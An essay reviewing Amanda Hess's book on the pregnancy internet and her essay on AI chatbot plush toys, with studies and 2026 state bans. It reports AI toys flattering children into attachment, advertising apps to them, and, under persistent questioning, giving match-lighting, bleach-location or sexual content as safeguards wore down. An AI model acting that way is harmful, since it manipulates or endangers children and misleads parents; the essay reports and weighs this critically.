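Hess criticizes freebirth influencers most harshly. They encourage women to give birth without a doctor or midwife, and promise a natural birth under the mother's control. Hess says the practice is often dangerous and makes the mother solely responsible for whether her child survives. Some in the movement explain a baby's death during birth as God's will. Near the end of the book, she attends an expensive retreat linked to a freebirth community. There, according to The New Republic's *My Digital Pregnancy*, a doctor whose cures derived from antisemitic conspiracy theories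 talked nonsense about her son's condition.

Still, she saw something of herself in these women. They tried to control pregnancy through diet, sunbathing and breathing exercises, while she tried to do it through information.

### Cameras and cribs

After the birth, Hess, who had been monitored herself, began monitoring her children. In a line quoted by Pickle Me This (2025), she describes "tracking my kids from a surveillance camera perched above their beds". The camera, a Nanit, uses machine learning to detect when a child moves and compiles a feed of clips for the parents to watch in the morning. Hess loved the clips. Then one night she lay down beside her son and saw what he saw, four glowing red lights in the corner. She concluded that parents can confuse surveillance with love, and she returns to this worry in her later essay on talking toys that send transcripts to parents.

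The Snoo, a robotic bassinet, rocks a crying baby and plays a whooshing sound. Its makers say babies sleep one to two hours longer in it on average. It also gives parents data on when the baby woke and fussed. Hess spent so long trying to make it work that she felt she was "troubleshooting my child". She thinks the data made her son's sleep harder to understand.

Her experience is weak evidence of how well the Snoo works. She bought it secondhand, without access to the company's help, and her baby might have slept badly anywhere. She made a similar point to Mother Jones, saying that babies who sleep well in a Snoo might have slept well anywhere.

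She has a better argument about medical monitoring at home. Her son needed oxygen tubes while he slept until he was seven months old, and she couldn't wait to get rid of them, while companies were selling parents of healthy babies a sock that measures pulse and oxygen. She recommends an audio monitor, which only lets her hear if her children are yelling. She sometimes wants a camera too, but expects she would check it constantly.

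### Eugenics, surveillance and individualism

According to Penguin Random House's page for *Second Life*, Hess shows how "American traditions of eugenics, surveillance, and hyper-individualism" return in these products. The book supports some parts of this claim better than others.

*Second Life* is strongest on surveillance, since Hess can count the trackers and describe the cameras, but the harm is harder to show. Many people fear that prosecutors will use data from period apps against women who have abortions or miscarriages, but lawyers who defend such women told Hess that they hadn't yet seen a case. The New Republic adds that doctors and nurses are usually the ones who report pregnant women to the authorities. Hess herself worries that apps get people used to the idea that some outside authority ought to watch a pregnancy. She may be right, but finding out would take a study of many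 users, and she relies mostly on her own experience.

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born, and historically it included forced sterilisation. Hess uses the word more broadly. She told Mother Jones that consumer technology is about optimisation, and that optimising the babies that are born is "just what eugenics is". She finds eugenics both in start-ups that screen embryos for many traits and in freebirthers who reject technology altogether. But if both screening and refusing to screen count as eugenic, the word seems to cover any choice a pregnant woman could make.

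Her narrower argument is much stronger. She told Publishers Weekly's *Digital Natal* (2025) that the pregnancy internet first treated her as an ideal customer, a white American with some disposable income, and then put her in a separate category after the diagnosis. She doesn't want to ban prenatal tests, but she objects that investors and researchers put a great deal of money into predicting and preventing disability and very little into care for disabled people. Someone could check this claim, but she gave Ackermann no figures.

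Hess argues that gadgets and parenting advice promote individualism by encouraging parents to focus ever more on their own children, even though parents need help from others. She joined a mutual aid group and would like to see public kitchens where people would share the work of feeding children. But she told Ackermann that technology is "not the root of the problem", and the United States had no federal paid parental leave long before the Snoo went on sale. The products seem to profit from isolation rather than cause it.

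"American" is the least convincing word in the publisher's claim. Nilsson was Swedish, and Hess explains why she blamed herself by going back to Ambroise Paré, a 16th-century French surgeon who thought a woman who stared at a picture of a bear might have a very hairy child. Lyz Lenz, in *Same old fears. Brand new technology*, sees the same belief in modern advice that pregnant women should consume the right content and avoid anxiety, which makes it, as Hess says, an old idea in a new product.

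### Reviews

Reviews of *Second Life* were mostly favorable. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and praised Hess for showing how pregnancy blurs the lines between information and advertising, and between monitoring and surveillance. Publishers Weekly's 2025 review called it "fierce and funny". An extract from the New York Times review, reprinted by the bookseller Allstora, calls it "engrossing" and praises her ear for marketing language, though publishers choose favorable extracts.

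The New Republic had the most substantial reservations. It liked Hess's honesty about her dependence on her phone, but found her criticism of the technology "somewhat muted" and thought she could seem "cavalier" about digital harms. It attributed this mostly to her awareness of the offline dangers that pregnant women face.

Specialists were more interested in disability. Burghardt, who teaches occupational therapy, values the book for recording how little attitudes have changed while tests have improved. She thinks it drifts from this theme in the sections on marketing, freebirth and maternity hospitals' advertising. MedHum's *Second Life by Amanda Hess* recommends the chapter "Growth" to clinicians and genetic counsellors. It also raises the objection that money and flexible work made Hess's generous outlook possible, and says that Hess agrees.

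According to Allstora, the *Washington Post* named *Second Life* one of its 50 notable works of nonfiction of 2025, and The New Republic put it among the year's best books. It doesn't seem to have won a major prize. The paperback came out on 5 May 2026.

### The critic as customer

Hess usually joins an online community for a while, writes about it and leaves. She told On the Media that with pregnancy this "critical distance was completely gone", even though she had analysed the internet for a living for years.

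She made up for some of this with records. World Literature Today's *One Story Speaking to Many* (2025) quotes her on her sources, which include thousands of screenshots, text messages and recordings, and her data archives and medical records. She narrates the birth in the third person, using details from a thousand-page hospital file. An outside reporter could have counted the trackers on a WebMD page but wouldn't have known that a user was opening Flo ten times a day with no interest in its advice.

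One drawback of the method is that Hess can't easily condemn products she kept using, which probably contributes to the muted tone that The New Republic noticed. Her case is also unusual. The syndrome occurs in about one in 11,000 births, and in her 2017 speech she had warned reporters against building an argument on the most dramatic story available. Her defence is that losing her place in the "normal" pregnancy internet let her see assumptions that don't really fit anyone. This defence works well for Flo's stock fetus, which doesn't represent any user's actual child.

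The book also affects her children's privacy. Hess took their photographs off her social media and calls her son Alma in the book, a name that an unknown user or bot had guessed for him online. She told Leonard that writing about her children's medical experiences was still "incredibly selfish", and she pointed out to Lindsay that she can delete her Instagram account but not the book.

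## The 2025 essay on chatbots in stuffed animals

Hess's essay "They're Stuffed Animals. They're Also A.I. Chatbots" ran in the Times on 15 August 2025, according to *Fuzzy cuddly chatbots for kids* (2025), a New Savanna blog post from two days later. Much of *Second Life*, which had come out three months earlier, was about devices that watch children, while the essay is about toys that talk to them. Hess argues that a talking toy does a parent's job badly and that a stuffed animal is better when it doesn't talk.

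### How the toys work

An AI toy sends a child's speech over the internet to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and plays back the model's reply. In *They're stuffed animals, they're also AI chatbots*, Hess describes visiting Curio, a company in Redwood City, California, that sells three such toys for $99 each. Grem is a fuzzy cube styled like an anime alien, Gabbo is a cuddly video game controller, and Grok is a rocket ship unrelated to the chatbot of the same name.

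A zipped pocket in the toy's back holds a voice box with a microphone, a speaker and Wi-Fi. It turns on when someone holds a button or shakes the toy, and Curio says the box stops listening after ten minutes of inactivity. At launch, the dialogue came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Axios' *Grimes teams up with startup on AI-equipped plush toy*. Curio adjusts the model for children as young as three and sends a transcript of every conversation to the parent's phone.

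The toys have no cameras, but the model still proposes games that need one. Grem suggested that Hess play "I Spy" with it.

### Hess's argument

At Curio's office, one of the founders, Sam Eaton, asked Grem about the pink spots on its face. Grem replied that it got more of them as it grew older, and asked Hess if she had anything that grew with her. She said she got more spots with age too. "We're like dot buddies," Grem said. Hess felt herself flush. The toy had found something they had in common and immediately turned it into an alliance, and she decided then that she would not introduce Grem to her children. (Grem doesn't grow older, so the thing they had in common was made up.)

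Her boldest claim is that Grem was "more like a replacement for me" than an improved teddy bear, since children already talk to their toys without expecting an answer. Her best evidence is Curio's advertising. In one video, a child cuts lemons with a kitchen knife while Gabbo sits on the counter and says encouraging things about lemonade. In another, the musician Grimes, who designed Grem, says that she doesn't want her children in front of screens and is really busy. A photo caption in The Star's reprint of the essay, *They’re stuffed animals. They’re also AI chatbots* (2025), describes such toys as an alternative to screen time "and to parental attention".

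Advertisements show what a company is selling, which may differ from what happens in people's homes. Hess also admits that she already uses a replacement for herself. Her children, then two and four, watched television for an hour each morning while she packed lunches or tried to write. If Grem took over that hour, it would replace the television, and Hess would be no more absent than before. Her argument therefore depends on the toy being at least as bad as television. She thinks it might be, and compares buying one to letting a mongoose loose in the playroom to kill the snakes you put there.

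Hess bases part of her reasoning on cartoons. Curio's other founder, Misha Sallee, told her that a walking, talking game console in the series *Adventure Time* had inspired Gabbo. Her own children knew Toodles, a tablet that floats behind Mickey Mouse in *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* and offers four tools that solve whatever problem has come up. Hess contrasts this with early Disney cartoons, in which the critic Matthew Crawford has written that most of the comedy came from frustration with physical objects. She thinks the newer shows teach children that their curiosity naturally ends inside a phone. An AI toy has no visible screen, but the child is still taking questions to a remote computer.

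Hess tested the toys for unsuitable content. Grem wouldn't discuss the phrase "globalize the intifada" and suggested talking about a favourite story. A friend of hers, a computer engineer, had more success with Grok. After enough questions about matches, knives, guns and bleach, it told him which rooms people usually keep bleach in. Hess wasn't very worried by this, since children can find frightening things on television too.

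Hess was more troubled that fear of bad content had led parents to read the transcripts. Psychologists use the term "transitional object" for the blanket or soft toy that helps a small child become separate from its parents. Parents can read what a child says to a Curio toy and influence what it says back. They can tell it that the child loves dinosaurs, or have it urge the child to follow a disciplinary programme at school. Hess wondered what happens to a child whose transitional object is never fully separate from the parents.

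Hess asks this as a question and gives no evidence of harm. A three-year-old who doesn't know about the transcripts may feel as private with Grem as with a blanket, and parents overhear most of what three-year-olds say anyway. It seems to me more important that parents can shape the toy's replies, because they can use it to pass on messages about things like behaviour at school.

Finally, Hess took out Grem's voice box, put it in a drawer and left the toy in the playroom. The next morning her sons invented a game in which they tickled each other's knees to win the toy. Then they threw it in the air and chanted "TV time!" It's a good ending, but it doesn't show how the boys would have played with the talking version, because they never encountered it.

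### Curio's case

Eaton told Hess that the toy was a "sidekick" that could make play more stimulating, so that parents wouldn't feel they had to put their children in front of a television. The founders said they had designed it to steer away from sex, violence, politics and swearing.

Curio says that it follows COPPA, the American law on children's data, that it gets parents' consent before processing anything, and that it gives data to vendors only after they sign a no-data-sharing agreement. Hess points out that Curio's privacy policy allows a child's data to reach OpenAI and Perplexity. Both statements can be true, since a language model has to receive a child's words to answer them.

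Curio charges no subscription and advises parents to decide how much daily use is right, as they would with screen time. The advice is sensible, though a little awkward from a company that told Hess in an advertisement to "ditch the tablet".

### How children have behaved with the toys

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on Curio's toys. In October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 played with all three characters in small groups over two sessions at the University of Washington. The researchers filmed the play and collected the transcripts from Curio's app.

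The toys acted as eager to be friends as Hess had found. When two boys mockingly asked one if it had chocolate on its face, it replied, "my favorite candy is you." The toys stayed friendly and often apologised when children called them ugly and dumb. Dangol and colleagues think this encouraged the children to go further, because nothing they said had consequences. One boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, which misheard him and started talking about rocks.

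So the friendliness Hess noticed is real, but these children were not fooled by it, and one called the toy "fake". In a University of Washington summary of the study, Dangol warns that such toys could manipulate children into attachment. That fear is reasonable, but the sessions didn't show it happening.

A younger child reacted very differently at home. A *Guardian* journalist wrote about a daughter, called Emma in the article, who spent a week with Grem. Emma wanted it turned off at first, but the extract in Briefly's *I love you too!* describes her as "hooked" once it was working, and she talked to it until bedtime. In a part quoted by Longreads, Emma tells Grem she loves it and Grem answers, "I love you too!" Emma then nearly went to bed without the rag that had been her most prized possession for four years.

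That rag is clearly a transitional object, and Grem almost replaced it through novelty and flattery alone. Hess raised a different problem, which was parents listening. Emma is only one child, and her parent may well have been right to guess that the novelty would wear off. But she was much closer in age to Hess's sons than the Washington children were, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for children, argues that children this young can't reliably tell AI from real people.

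According to Dezeen, University of Cambridge researchers observed young children with Gabbo, a Curio toy, for a report called *AI in the Early Years*. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The researchers also found that Gabbo repeatedly blocked pretend play and social play. This finding supports Hess's view that the silent version is the better toy.

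Some evidence, however, suggests that a talking toy can leave room for imagination, at least when the child invents the character. In a Brookings article, one co-author describes watching two children, aged 5 and 6, name an AI toy "Gremmy", tie a bow round its ear and tuck it into a doll's bed, as children do with ordinary toys. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 brought in their own toys and used software to give them voices, personalities and rules. They mostly designed kind, helpful characters. When the chatbot didn't act like the toy they had in mind, they usually corrected it and tried again, though few went back to change its settings.

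The evidence supports Hess's doubts about screens fairly well. When the Washington children asked for music, the toys sometimes told them to use the Curio app, and two boys complained that the toy was "advertising". Common Sense Media (2026) found the same problem more widely. Some supposed alternatives to screens sent children to apps, videos and paid content.

Her comparison with Toodles is weaker, because the real toys solved very little. They recognised "go to sleep" as the command to stop but not "go to bed", and kept talking over children who told them to be quiet. One boy said his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children shook the toys, shouted at them and banged them on the head, which is much closer to the old cartoons Hess prefers. Better software would presumably remove a lot of this frustration, and her worry would then apply more strongly.

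The researchers also gave children an unfinished comic in which a toy mentions a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. A girl thought it should apologise, and said she wouldn't tell it secrets again. These children were responding to an invented scenario, but they plainly expected a toy to keep a secret. A child might react similarly if a parent quoted from the transcripts.

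None of this research tests whether the toys replace parents. Adults were present throughout the Washington sessions, and Dangol and colleagues note that children may behave differently at home or after longer use. Hess has unexpected support from Sherrie Rollins Westin, the chief executive of Sesame Workshop. Hess had listed Elmo's talking smartphone among the gadgets that worried her, but Giella reports in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (2026) that Westin has now ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it could compete with the connection between adult and child.

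### Unsuitable content

Hess may have dismissed this problem too quickly. In tests published in January 2026, Common Sense Media judged 27 percent of AI toys' outputs inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. That figure depends on what the testers asked, and a child might never ask the same things. But in 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, had found that a teddy bear called Kumma would explain how to light a match and engage in sexually explicit conversation. Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, notes that Kumma's safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversation went on, much as Grok's had with Hess's friend.

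In *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, Raicu writes that Kumma's maker withdrew the bear and put it back on sale a week later. Raicu also describes a toy that lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was part of China.

Curio fares better than its competitors. In its 2026 report, PIRG called the safeguards on Curio's Grok toy strong but warned that the toy picks up everything said around it when it is on. Hess's relaxed attitude was therefore reasonable for the toys she tried, but less so for the market as a whole.

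### The bans of 2026

On 24 November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys that let children talk to AI chatbots. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban starts at the end of February 2027, too late for Christmas, as Cluley points out in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*. California will also pause sales of the toys to children under 16, as Belsky reports in *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026). A federal bill has also been introduced, and a Maryland bill failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

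Hochul's reasons were privacy, inappropriate conversations and the manipulation of children's feelings. Hess had written about all three, but in her essay she decides only what to do with one toy in her own house and takes no position on regulation. She also doesn't discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Second Life* she had criticised a crib camera that uses machine learning, but as a product for anxious parents. Neither work is evidence of her views on AI policy.

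Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the California bill while it was before the legislature. He argued that researchers know very little about AI toys and that a ban lasting until 2031 would keep it that way. He also thought the Kumma case showed that public scrutiny could make a company fix its product. Supporters of a ban can reply that children shouldn't have to use a toy for years so that researchers can find out whether it is harmful.

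A ban on sales would make it much harder to follow families who have had one of these toys at home for a year or two, which is probably the only way to answer Hess's question about the transitional object. It wouldn't end all research, since Xiao and colleagues used their own software rather than a commercial toy.
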